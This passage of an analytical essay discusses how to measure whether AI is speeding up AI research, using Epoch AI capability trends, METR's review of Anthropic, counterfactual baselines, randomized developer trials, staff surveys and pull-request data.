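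A broken line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so a better fit alone isn't evidence of a break. Epoch AI therefore compared the two lines using the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC), which reward a close fit and penalize extra parameters. Lower scores are better, and the broken line scored 43.6 against 48.8 on AIC and 47.0 against 50.4 on BIC. The AIC gap corresponds to odds of about 13.5 to 1 in favor of a break. But AIC penalizes extra parameters too lightly in small samples, and the standard correction for 17 data points reduces the odds to about 4 to 1.

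Epoch AI also redrew its data at random 2,000 times. The broken line scored better than the straight one in 90% of the redrawn datasets on AIC and in about 80% on BIC. The 90% intervals are 1.3 to 3.1 for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the break. Four years of results from the whole industry thus make a speed-up likely but don't show whether it was more or less than twofold, and one developer's results over a single year will usually be less conclusive.

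Progress can also speed up without a sudden break. In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI compared eight curves, including a straight line, an exponential and a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early results, measured the curve's prediction errors over the following six months, then added one more result and repeated the process. Judging the curves by these errors guards against choosing one that fits past data well only because it is flexible.

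On the three measures that showed acceleration, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. However, several steadily accelerating curves did nearly as well on each measure. We therefore can't tell from public data whether progress moved once to a faster constant pace or has been getting faster all along. The difference matters because only continual speeding up resembles self-sustaining acceleration.

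The pair of lines also shows that part of the 2024 speed-up was a one-time gain. In mid-September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, Epoch AI's trend for reasoning models stood at 137.3 points and its trend for non-reasoning models at 132.6. At the old pace, gaining those nearly 5 points would have taken almost nine months. A broken line can't include a jump, so it treats the jump as faster growth. An assessor who finds that a developer made two years of progress in one year should check whether a one-time gain explains it.

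A new speed-up takes time to show. Epoch AI's September 2026 fit gives a 90% range for the next record-setting model. The top of that range was about 5 points above the trend in June 2026 and 6 points above it in November. If the pace doubled from 14 to 28 points a year, the frontier would pull ahead of the old trend by 14 points a year and take about five months to leave the range. By then it would have made as much progress as the old pace would have produced in about ten months. A public test of this kind would take even longer to detect a smaller speed-up.

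### Which models to count, and when

Analysts usually date a model by its release, because the public rarely learns when a developer finished training it. A constant delay between training and release shifts the trend line without changing its slope. But if a developer shortens the delay from six months to three over a year, it releases 15 months' worth of work in 12 months, which looks like a speed-up of 1.25 even though its research is no faster. If longer safety testing increases the delay, progress looks slower than it is.

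Developers also have unreleased models, and METR had access to some of them when it reviewed Anthropic in November 2026. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, including them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The baseline must also include models that the developer had finished but not released during that earlier period. Otherwise, the comparison overstates the speed-up.

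A single developer can speed up just by catching up. In late November 2025, Anthropic's best model on Epoch AI's index was Claude Opus 4.5, with 150.0 points, about 3 behind the leader, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro. In June 2026, Anthropic took the lead with Claude Fable 5, at 162.5. Over that period, Anthropic's score rose at about 23 points a year and the frontier's at about 17. Compared with the trend of 14 points a year, Anthropic sped up by a factor of 1.6 and the frontier by 1.2. Catching up is usually easier than leading, because others have already shown what works, so I would give the frontier's figure more weight as a sign that research is getting faster.

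Industry totals can also mislead. Todd found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so the total could accelerate as Anthropic's share rose, even if neither company grew faster than before.

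A developer that releases models more often can also appear to progress faster. To account for this, Epoch AI prepared its data in four ways. In one, it kept only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and in another, it filled in a score for every day between records. Its conclusions held in all four, so the 2024 acceleration is unlikely to have been a by-product of release schedules.

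The results are most fragile when the new trend depends on a single model. Anthropic fitted trends to its own version of the ECI after it tested Claude Mythos Preview. The slope rose 1.9-fold with the break at Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.3-fold with the break one model later, at Claude Opus 4.6.

### Did progress speed up again in 2026?

Claude Mythos Preview prompted the dispute over a second speed-up. Anthropic released it to a limited group in April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6, and on Anthropic's own index it represented about six months of normal progress. Todd noted that allowing another month for a full release would make this six months of progress in three. Outside analysts estimated that Mythos would score about 161 on Epoch AI's index, though Todd heard that this was probably slightly too high. Even 161 is only about a point and a half above the trend that Epoch AI later fitted,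 well inside its 90% range.

Todd thought that the two indexes used different benchmarks and wondered which to trust. A reader replied that both results came from the same Anthropic scores, which the outside analysts had converted to Epoch AI's scale to chart Mythos alongside models from OpenAI and Google. If the reader was right, much of the apparent conflict came from comparing Mythos with different groups of models. Mythos was far ahead of the trend in Anthropic's earlier models but close to the industry trend.

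Todd thought the jump most likely came from chance or catching up, along with an unusually large training run. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested it was about five times larger, and Anthropic couldn't keep scaling up at that rate. He thought it less likely, but possible, that AI had sped up Anthropic's researchers enough to produce the jump. He proposed watching whether the next one or two major models also scored above the ECI trend.

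Time horizons did not clearly show whether progress had sped up, even before METR's tasks ran out. Todd judged Claude Opus 4.6 to be slightly above trend for tasks that it completes half the time, and on trend or slightly below for tasks that it completes 80% of the time. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* saw a similar split, with the 80% measure returning to its older, slower slope after OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. One said that some METR staff thought noise had inflated the recent 50% figures. *METR Time Horizons* had itself predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027 because developers could not keep scaling up reinforcement learning so quickly once it took up a sizable share of their compute.

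The next major models were not clearly above trend on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 in late April, 1.6 points above the line, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, half a point above. Epoch AI's fit includes both models, which pulls the line toward them, but it also includes 11 others. None of the models in its data released between then and mid-August beat Fable 5, and by mid-August the trend had reached 164.5. On September 1, Epoch AI still described the frontier as having advanced in a straight line since September 2024, so Todd's caution looked right at that point.

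The evidence changed in November, when Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 and noted that this was above the trend for reasoning models before OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On that trend, the top score would have reached about 168 in mid-November and 174 in April 2027, so the model arrived about five months early. If the pace of progress had doubled in June, the top score would have reached almost exactly 174 by mid-November.

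One unusually strong model would look the same, however, and 174 is at the top of Epoch AI's 90% range. Records are also high by selection, since analysts notice the models that do best. Epoch AI's scores also change between editions. GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 in one edition and 153.3 in a later one, a difference of about a month's progress. In 2026 Epoch AI also replaced the statistical method behind the index (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*), so scores from different months may not be strictly comparable. A revision of 1.3 points can't explain a gap of 6 points, but the gap still rests on very few models.

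In its review of Anthropic, published the same month, METR reached a similar conclusion. It estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Almost all of that baseline period falls after the 2024 break, when progress was already faster, so the earlier acceleration can't explain the result. But the review covers only one developer and relies partly on models that outsiders can't test. Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at public models could see a one-time jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace.

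By mid-November 2026, public data pointed to a second speed-up, but they could also have reflected a run of strong models from one company. Further records should help settle this. If the older trend still holds, few models should beat 174 before spring 2027. If the pace has doubled, the frontier should pass 180 by early February.

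## Estimating how fast progress would have been without AI

Even if new records confirm a second speed-up, they won't show how much of it AI caused. Suppose a developer's pace of capability progress has doubled, and AI accounts for three quarters of the increase. Without AI, extra chips, new staff or other causes would have raised the pace to 1.25 times the old one. The capability multiplier is 2 ÷ 1.25, or 1.6, so the developer falls short of a threshold that requires a multiplier of 2. If AI also contributed during the baseline period, the pace without AI would be lower and the multiplier higher.

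There are several ways to estimate the counterfactual rate. All of them depend on first deciding what "without AI" means.

### Defining the world without AI

Researchers who develop language models need models to study, so "without AI" has to mean that they may train and test models but may not use them as assistants. This definition leaves open which assistants to exclude.

Suppose the developer that gains 15 units a year from better algorithms with AI's help would gain 12.5 without its newest model, 10 with only the models that existed in 2022, and 7.5 if no language model had ever helped. Its algorithmic multiplier is then 1.2, 1.5 or 2, depending on which of these is used as the baseline.

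Removing only the newest model makes sense when the question is about that model. For instance, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask how much more productive Anthropic's research would have to become with Claude Opus 4.8 than with Opus 4.7 for acceleration to sustain itself. But this comparison is a poor basis for a threshold because the gains accumulate across models. If each of five successive models makes algorithmic progress 1.2 times as fast as it was with the model before, progress ends up about 2.5 times as fast, but the comparison never shows a speed-up of more than 1.2 times.

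Removing every language model avoids that problem, but fewer and fewer researchers can say how they would work without any. A fixed cut-off date, such as 2024, which OpenAI uses, as do Kokotajlo and Lifland, is more practical because companies have records of how their staff worked at the time. A 2022 cut-off would usually give a larger multiplier, because it also counts the help researchers got from chatbots and coding assistants in 2023 and 2024. Anthropic's policy refers to "significant AI contributions" without a date, so Anthropic has to decide when the contributions became significant.

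Choosing a cut-off date leaves open how to treat AI that works inside the training process. Developers train models on *synthetic data*, written by other models, and use models to grade a model's answers during training. People could do only a little of this work. Grading 100 million answers at a minute each would take one person more than 800 working years. A company whose researchers worked twice as fast but had no automated grading might be unable to build today's reasoning models at any price. If the estimate counts that loss, AI may have more than doubled the pace of progress as soon as developers came to depend on such methods, before anyone thought of AI as speeding up researchers.

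One response is to count only work that employees would otherwise have done, which includes writing training code but not grading 100 million answers. This is close to what most people mean by AI speeding up research, but the boundary is unclear, since employees do write some training tasks and AI can write thousands more. Counting only research engineering gives a clearer boundary, and experiments can measure the speed-up. However, a model that was mediocre at engineering but extremely good at producing training tasks could then cause rapid progress while the measured speed-up stayed small. A threshold could cover both cases by applying when AI doubles the work researchers get done or when overall progress runs 1.5 times as fast for any reason.

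A simpler solution is to extend Kokotajlo and Lifland's exception for AI-generated data to any method in ordinary use by the cut-off date. Automated grading as it worked in 2024 would then remain available, and only the benefit of using newer models as graders would count as AI assistance. A developer could estimate that benefit by training two small models, one with the older graders and one with the newer ones, though the result might not hold at larger scale.

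The last choice is whether to assume that researchers have time to reorganize without AI. If a company lost its AI tools tomorrow, engineers would struggle with code that AI had written, and many projects would stall. If it had never had the tools, it would have hired more engineers, chosen projects that needed less code and kept up its staff's skills. Suppose a research group's output is 100 with AI, falls to 40 in the first weeks without it and recovers to 60 after a year. The drop to 40 implies that AI makes the group 2.5 times as productive, while the recovery to 60 implies about 1.7 times.

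Researchers also need time to adapt when they gain AI. A commenter on METR researcher Thomas Kwa's analysis of Anthropic's code output gave an example. Suppose coding used to take half of researchers' time and other work has to keep pace with it. Even instant coding can then at most double their output, and only if they move all the time they save into the other work.

Thresholds concern sustained rates of progress, so it makes more sense to estimate progress after researchers have had time to adapt to working without newer AI. A workable counterfactual is the same developer with the same chips and research budget, using only the AI tools and automated training methods it had on a fixed date, after its staff have had about a year to adjust. Estimates that use different counterfactuals are not comparable, even if both are called "multipliers".

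### Subtracting growth in compute and staff

Economists often measure technological progress as the growth that remains after subtracting growth in labor and capital. An assessor can do the same for AI by first subtracting training compute from capability progress, which leaves algorithmic progress. The assessor then estimates how fast algorithms would have improved given only the growth in human staff and in compute for experiments.

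For the second step, Cunningham and colleagues provide a formula for the growth of research effort:

growth of research effort = sum over inputs of (share of spending × growth rate of the input)

The inputs to research are researchers, experiment compute and *inference compute* (the compute that runs AI assistants). The return to research is the past growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the past growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues use rough public figures of threefold a year for both, so the return is 1. To estimate how fast progress would have been without AI, an assessor would apply that return to the growth in researchers and experiment compute alone.

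For example, a developer might split its research budget equally between staff and experiment compute. If its staff doubles in a year and its compute triples, research effort grows by the square root of 2 × 3, or about 2.45-fold, so algorithms should also improve about 2.45-fold without AI. If they improve sixfold, they have doubled 2.6 times instead of 1.3, which is an algorithmic multiplier of 2.

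The multiplier is sensitive to the return to research, falling from 2.5 with a return of 0.8 to 1.6 with a return of 1.25. The formula is exact only while algorithms improve at a constant rate, which Cunningham and colleagues don't expect to last if AI starts to accelerate its own development. The most serious weakness is that the method attributes to AI any progress from sources the assessor failed to measure, including better data, better hires and lucky discoveries.

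The scale effects described earlier can also make the first step go wrong. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate them with an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of compute and algorithmic quality. As long as compute is the smaller, doubling it quadruples capability. An assessor who subtracted one doubling for compute would credit the other to better algorithms, even though the algorithms had not changed.

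Researchers have tried only parts of this method. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much companies spend on inference compute for research, so they assumed a growth rate for research effort. METR had access to Anthropic's compute figures and is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the company's speed-up, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a news report on the assessment. That conclusion is safer than a full estimate of the rate without AI, because it only requires comparing compute growth in two periods.

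### Keeping a ledger of improvements

A developer could instead record every improvement to its methods, how much training compute each one saves, and whether a person or an AI found it. Leaving out the improvements found by AI would give an estimate of what people would have achieved alone. Cunningham and colleagues consider the share of technical advances produced by AI one of the biggest unknowns.

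Anthropic has tried an informal version. When Claude Mythos Preview performed well above the trend of its earlier models, Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research. It considered the interviews its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to substantiate publicly. Zvi reports that later in 2026, Anthropic gave METR records attributing progress to specific staff, along with internal documents on research that AI had done autonomously.

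A ledger shows who made a discovery but not how long it would have taken without AI. Suppose a developer finds 12 equally valuable improvements in a year, two of which come from AI. Removing those two gives a multiplier of 12 ÷ 10, or 1.2. But if AI also wrote the code for the other ten, and people could have finished only six of them without it, the multiplier is 2. The difference matters because Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting them.

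A ledger can also exaggerate AI's contribution. If people would have found the same improvement a month later, AI saved only a month. Improvements also overlap, so two changes that each halve the compute needed may together save less than three quarters of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that it takes a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm has improved a model, so entries arrive late. A ledger is therefore a poor way to calculate the multiplier, though it can give early warning that AI has begun to make important discoveries.

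### Taking AI away from some researchers

A company could randomly assign some teams to work with older models and compare their results with those of teams using the newest. Random assignment removes most rival causes, because both groups work in the same company, in the same year, with the same methods available. The company would need a measure of each team's research output. If the standard deviation of teams' quarterly output is half the average and the newest model raises output by a fifth, the company would need about 100 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few developers are likely to have 200 comparable research teams.

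The groups would also affect each other. Teams with older models would benefit from code and findings that other teams produced with newer ones, which would make AI's effect look smaller. But if both groups share the same chips, teams with better AI may run more experiments and leave fewer chips for the rest. The gap between the groups would then overstate the company's overall gain.

Cunningham and colleagues propose a randomized trial to measure the productivity gained from more capable models. They also suggest giving teams random amounts of staff and experiment compute, to see how far one can replace the other. They concede that this would be expensive and that extra AI labor could stand in for extra staff. Chan and colleagues recommend randomized comparisons of people and AI, but rate them as much more work than staff surveys. Researchers have run trials on individual tasks, but it is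 unclear whether any company has restricted whole teams to older models for months.

Interruptions in access to AI could serve as natural experiments. If a company's AI tools fail unexpectedly for a day, the company can compare the amount of code its staff wrote and the number of experiments they started that day with the same figures for the days before and after. A failure that affects only some teams is best. The company needs only outage times and activity logs, which it probably has already.

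But a day is too short to measure research progress. Staff can spend it on reading and meetings and catch up later, so logged activity may drop sharply even if the company loses almost nothing. Experiments that are already running continue, which hides part of the loss. A longer interruption would reveal more, but it would still measure the effect of a sudden loss, before anyone has reorganized. An interruption also usually removes one model while older ones still work. It therefore tests how much researchers depend on a tool day to day, and gives at best a rough idea of the multiplier. As with the team trials, it is unclear whether any developer has analyzed its outages for this purpose.

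### Asking researchers directly

Surveys are the cheapest method, and companies already use them. In informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat in October 2026, staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Infobae reports that METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, because staff had put little effort into them and because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same factor. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that AI is speeding up research at the company, but that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

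Part of the trouble with these surveys is that a question like "How much faster do you work?" is about researcher uplift, and each person may imagine a different world without AI. A better survey would describe that world and ask people how much less progress the whole company would have made in it.

Cunningham and colleagues propose asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. If managers expected 20% more progress from either change alone but 100% more from both together, extra labor without extra chips would achieve little, and the same would probably apply to AI labor. Managers have made decisions about staff and chips, so they have more experience to draw on than researchers who must imagine their work without AI. But they may know that a high answer could trigger safety obligations or please investors.

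### Rival causes and the traces they leave

A cause other than AI can explain a speed-up only if its contribution to progress changed. If a developer's training compute grew fourfold a year in both periods, compute contributed the same amount to each, and the speed-up must have come from something else.

**Compute growth.** An assessor should look at the compute that went into each model as well as the number of chips a company owns. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went into final training runs, while the rest went into experiments. Such a developer could double the compute in its final training runs, without buying any chips, by moving a tenth of its R&D compute over from experiments. The resulting models would usually be larger and more expensive to run.

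**Hiring.** Leading developers' staff grew an estimated two- to threefold a year, roughly, between 2022 and 2025. Faster hiring should speed up progress only after some months, once the new staff have settled in, and mostly in the teams that grew. Recruiting a few exceptional researchers would show up in records of who found which improvement, but not in headcount.

**A new training method** typically produces a jump or a burst of fast progress, concentrated in the skills that the method trains best, and rivals get the same benefit once they copy it. The burst should fade as the method matures, as *METR Time Horizons* predicts for reinforcement learning. But a slowdown would not prove that AI had played no part. Cunningham and colleagues show that AI could itself cause a temporary "growth spurt" by quickly improving components that have little room left to improve. For example, software that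 already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can at most double its efficiency.

A speed-up that comes from catching up with other developers should fade once the developer leads. METR estimated Anthropic's speed-up at 1.9 using only Anthropic's models but 1.4 using models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR also warned that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast by comparison.

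**Tuning to benchmarks.** If developers train their models to do well on particular tests, scores rise faster than real ability. The sign of this is a widening gap between a model's scores on well-known tests and on new or private ones. Tuning can distort comparisons between companies in either direction. Bot Mutiny gives two explanations that METR considered for the difference between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. In the second case, tuning may have made the industry's past progress look faster than it was, so 1.4 would be too low.

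If AI is making research faster, progress should speed up after staff start using a better model, most in the teams that use it most, and in several areas of research at about the same time. This pattern is not conclusive, because teams that are already moving fast may adopt new tools sooner. METR judged that AI probably caused most of Anthropic's speed-up by October 2026, but that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

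### The data that companies could publish

Cunningham and colleagues list data that they think AI companies could feasibly publish. They most want to know how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside companies, how companies divide R&D spending among staff, data, experiments and AI assistants, and how much models contribute directly to research.

| Data requested | What it would help to estimate | What outsiders have now |
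|---|---|---|
| Training compute of models since 2024 | Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Estimates from 3-fold to 10-fold a year |
| Efficiency gains at several training scales | Whether better algorithms depend on larger training runs | Estimates of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at frontier scale |
| Compute used after the main training run | The effect of newer training methods | Very little |
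| Staff by seniority, with researchers and engineers separate | Growth in human research effort | Total staff, growing 2- to 3-fold a year |
| Spending on experiment compute, by research area and over time | How far scarce chips hold back research | Estimates of its share of compute at a few developers |
| Spending on inference compute for research, by area and over time | How much AI labor research uses | Almost nothing |
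| Total yearly R&D spending, with an index of input prices | Growth in research effort, as a cross-check | Estimates for several companies, but not over time |
| Spending on training data | The contribution of data | Very little |
| Results of autonomous AI on real training problems | What AI can contribute without people | Benchmarks that may not resemble real work |

OpenAI has given one relevant figure on inference. In July 2026 it reported that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months. It did not give the share itself, so outsiders can't tell whether the assistants now use a large part of that compute or still a small one. Cunningham and colleagues also want interviews with staff about where AI is still weak at research.

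Most of the list concerns inputs, so it would help the subtraction method most. An assessor with everything on the list would still have to choose a counterfactual and assume a return to research, but could see causes other than AI, such as faster hiring or a shift of chips into training runs.

At least one company already collects much of this data. Anthropic gave METR access to data on training compute by research area, headcount, spending on AI agents over time and past gains in algorithmic efficiency. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic then removed from the public version most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would give other developers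 "a roadmap" for going faster. His argument is strong for a list of specific improvements but much weaker for yearly totals, such as the number of researchers or the share of compute used for experiments.

Companies may be reluctant to publish even totals if their rivals don't. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) suggest in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that companies make joint voluntary commitments or that governments arrange for them to share information. Chan and colleagues propose that governments collect some of the figures confidentially, including how companies divide their compute, and possibly publish only industry-wide totals. Such totals would protect trade secrets, but outsiders couldn't use them to check one company's claim about its multiplier.

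## Measuring how much AI speeds up researchers

An assessor can also measure how much more researchers get done with AI than without it. This requires a measure of research output, but no figures on training compute or algorithmic efficiency. Research output is hard to measure, so most of the studies cover software developers.

Estimates of the typical speed-up range from below 1 (a slowdown) in early 2025 to about 4 in spring 2026. Part of this difference is real, because coding tools improved greatly in the meantime. But the studies also measured different things and called them all a speed-up.

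### Faster tasks and more valuable work

Suppose an engineer spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents and half writing *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. Without AI, a document takes one hour and a pull request takes five, so she finishes four documents and 0.8 of a pull request. With AI, a pull request takes one hour, so she finishes four of each.

In this example from METR (2026), her speed-up depends on which work one counts. The work she used to do in an 8-hour day would now take 4.8 hours, a speed-up of 1.67. The work she now does in a day would have taken 24 hours without AI, a speed-up of 3. The value of what she produces rises by a factor between these two. If that value is the square root of documents times pull requests, so that each is worth less without the other, it rises by a factor of 2.24.

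Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, derive the same ordering for anyone who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks to produce the most value. The ordering can fail if people misjudge how much AI helps them, or if they use it partly to learn for later.

Researcher uplift should measure the gain in value, so the assessor wants the 2.24. But if asked how much faster she did today's work, the engineer would answer 3. The gap between the two figures widens as AI makes more tasks quick to do, because people take on work they would never have done by hand. METR calls these "Cadillac tasks". Kwa (2026) gives an example from his colleagues at METR, a tool that draws a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on each other. AI may build such a tool 20 times as fast as a person could but bring the project hardly any closer to completion.

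### Randomized trials on single tasks

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes METR's first trial, which ran from February to June 2025. METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. The developers listed tasks they wanted to do anyway, which took two hours on average. For each of the 246 tasks, a simulated coin flip determined whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Because the developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, they could not make AI look better by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

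Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent less of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

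This slowdown result is out of date. The models are old, and only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. The developers also needed little help, since they had worked on their projects for an average of five years. Becker and colleagues warn against generalizing to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI could have helped a lot even then. The finding about perception is less dated. The developers had just done the work, and they were wrong about whether AI had made them faster or slower.

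METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. METR (2026) reported that AI cut the time per task by 18% for these ten and by 4% for the newcomers, equivalent to working 1.22 and 1.04 times as fast. The intervals for the change in time, −38% to +9% for the returning developers and −15% to +9% for the newcomers, both include zero.

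METR believes that the true effect was larger, because the trial missed many of the people and tasks that AI helped most. More developers than before refused to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take a person 20 hours.

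Leaving out a few such tasks can hide most of the effect. Suppose a developer submits eight two-hour tasks, which AI shortens by 10%, and holds back two 20-hour tasks that AI can finish in 2 hours each. The trial shows a speed-up of 1.1. Over all ten tasks, AI cuts 56 hours to 18.4, a speed-up of 3. But if the developer would never have spent 20 hours on either long task, 3 is too high as a measure of value. The trial's data are not enough to determine the correct figure between 1.1 and 3.

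The first trial had a milder form of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a speed-up of 6% across the second trial, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who gained most. These estimates cover only the tasks that developers were willing to submit, and reanalyzing the data can't recover what is missing. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the method "now unreliable" but still concludes that recent models speed up developers materially.

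The other difficulty is that developers now give a task to an AI agent and work on something else while it runs, so it is unclear how long either task took. METR (2026) tried to get around this by analyzing 5,305 records of sessions that seven of its technical staff had with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work in each session. The analysis measured the time with AI by counting the ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message, with each window counted once even if several agents were running.

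By this measure, the seven were between 1.5 and 13 times as fast. The person with the largest speed-up ran more than two agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one. A trial that has people do one task at a time would miss any gain from running several agents at once.

However, METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound. The language model tended to estimate longer times than people did, and the records leave out everything the staff did without AI. Someone who is four times as fast for half the day and no faster for the other half is only 2.5 times as fast overall. Some of the work was also of little value. In a sample of eight pull requests, staff said that without AI they would not have done about three and a half of them.

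### What people say about their own speed

In a late 2024 survey, four researchers working on frontier AI gave a median estimate that AI progress was 1.15 times as fast as it would have been without any AI from after 2022. This measure is closer to the algorithmic multiplier than to researcher uplift. With four respondents, the survey is useful mainly as a reminder of how small insiders thought the effect was at the time.

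METR ran a much larger survey between February and April 2026, with 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. It asked separately about speed and value. The questions on value included how long it would have taken to deliver work as valuable as last month's without AI, and how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would need to hire to replace them. The median answers were 3x for speed and 1.4x to 2x for value. The median respondent put the gain in value at 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026, and expected 2.5x in March 2027.

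Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part in its survey, and those who did may have unusual views about AI. Two of the value questions should have produced equivalent answers but didn't. METR looked closely at seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could check the public work of two, and is confident that both overstated the gain.

Anthropic reports staff surveys in its *system cards*, the documents it publishes about the abilities and risks of new models. Fewer than 20 people answered each of the surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. For Opus 4.5, the median answer was a 2x increase in productivity and the mean was above 3x, so a few high answers raised the mean. The answers for Opus 4.6 were broadly in line with the 2x increase that METR's respondents reported. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic polled 130 people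 on its internal chat, and the typical answer was about 4x.

It is unclear what the 4 refers to. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives one straightforward reading, that Anthropic would be just as well off without AI if its technical staff could do four hours of work in every hour. Redwood Research would expect powerful AI much sooner if the gain were that large. But staff answering a chat poll quickly may have meant only that they wrote code four times as fast. Todd reports that in a separate poll of 18 researchers, only one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level colleague.

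METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the staff survey cited in the report provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR criticized the number of respondents, the survey's framing and the coarseness of its questions.

Self-reports tend to overstate the speed-up for several reasons. People asked about speed usually think of the work they do now, which includes tasks they chose because AI is good at them. They remember an agent building something in ten minutes more clearly than a morning spent in meetings. Some developers in METR's first trial found working with AI less tiring, and people can easily mistake less effort for less time. Staff at an AI company also have reasons to think well of its product.

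The first trial offers a rough way to correct for this. Developers believed they were 1.25 times as fast when they were 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, their estimate of 4 would fall to about 2.7. But this correction is based on 16 people using tools from early 2025. Developers have since had much more practice judging how much AI helps them, which would reduce the error, but they also have many more Cadillac tasks to be impressed by, which would increase it.

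Surveys are still worth running, because they are cheap and companies can repeat them with every model. METR recommends asking about value rather than speed, and asking managers or productivity researchers, who may give less biased answers than people judging their own work. It also wants to survey the same people again later. If someone who predicted a gain of 2.5 for next March still reports 2 then, an assessor can take that into account when interpreting that person's answers.

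### Counting what people produce

Companies already record the code their staff write, so counting output takes little extra work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. By April 2026, the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

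Much of that increase might have had causes other than AI. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. They estimate, in their main analysis, that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Developers gained about 12% as soon as they adopted AI, and the rest came gradually as they used it more. Two other statistical methods gave multipliers of only 1.14 and 1.18, neither significant at the 5% level, though He and colleagues argue that these methods underestimate an effect that grows with use.

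The company did not assign AI at random, and early adopters were already far more productive than their colleagues, so the size of the effect remains uncertain. The company also gave its staff unlimited access to AI tools, which makes it a favorable case. The gain was 44% in code projects started since 2022 and 12% in older ones. AI research is probably more like the newer projects.

Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting up their work, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. But He and colleagues could not measure what the added code was worth. Pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Developers did not reverse earlier changes at a higher rate, so quality did not suddenly collapse, but subtler problems could take longer to appear.

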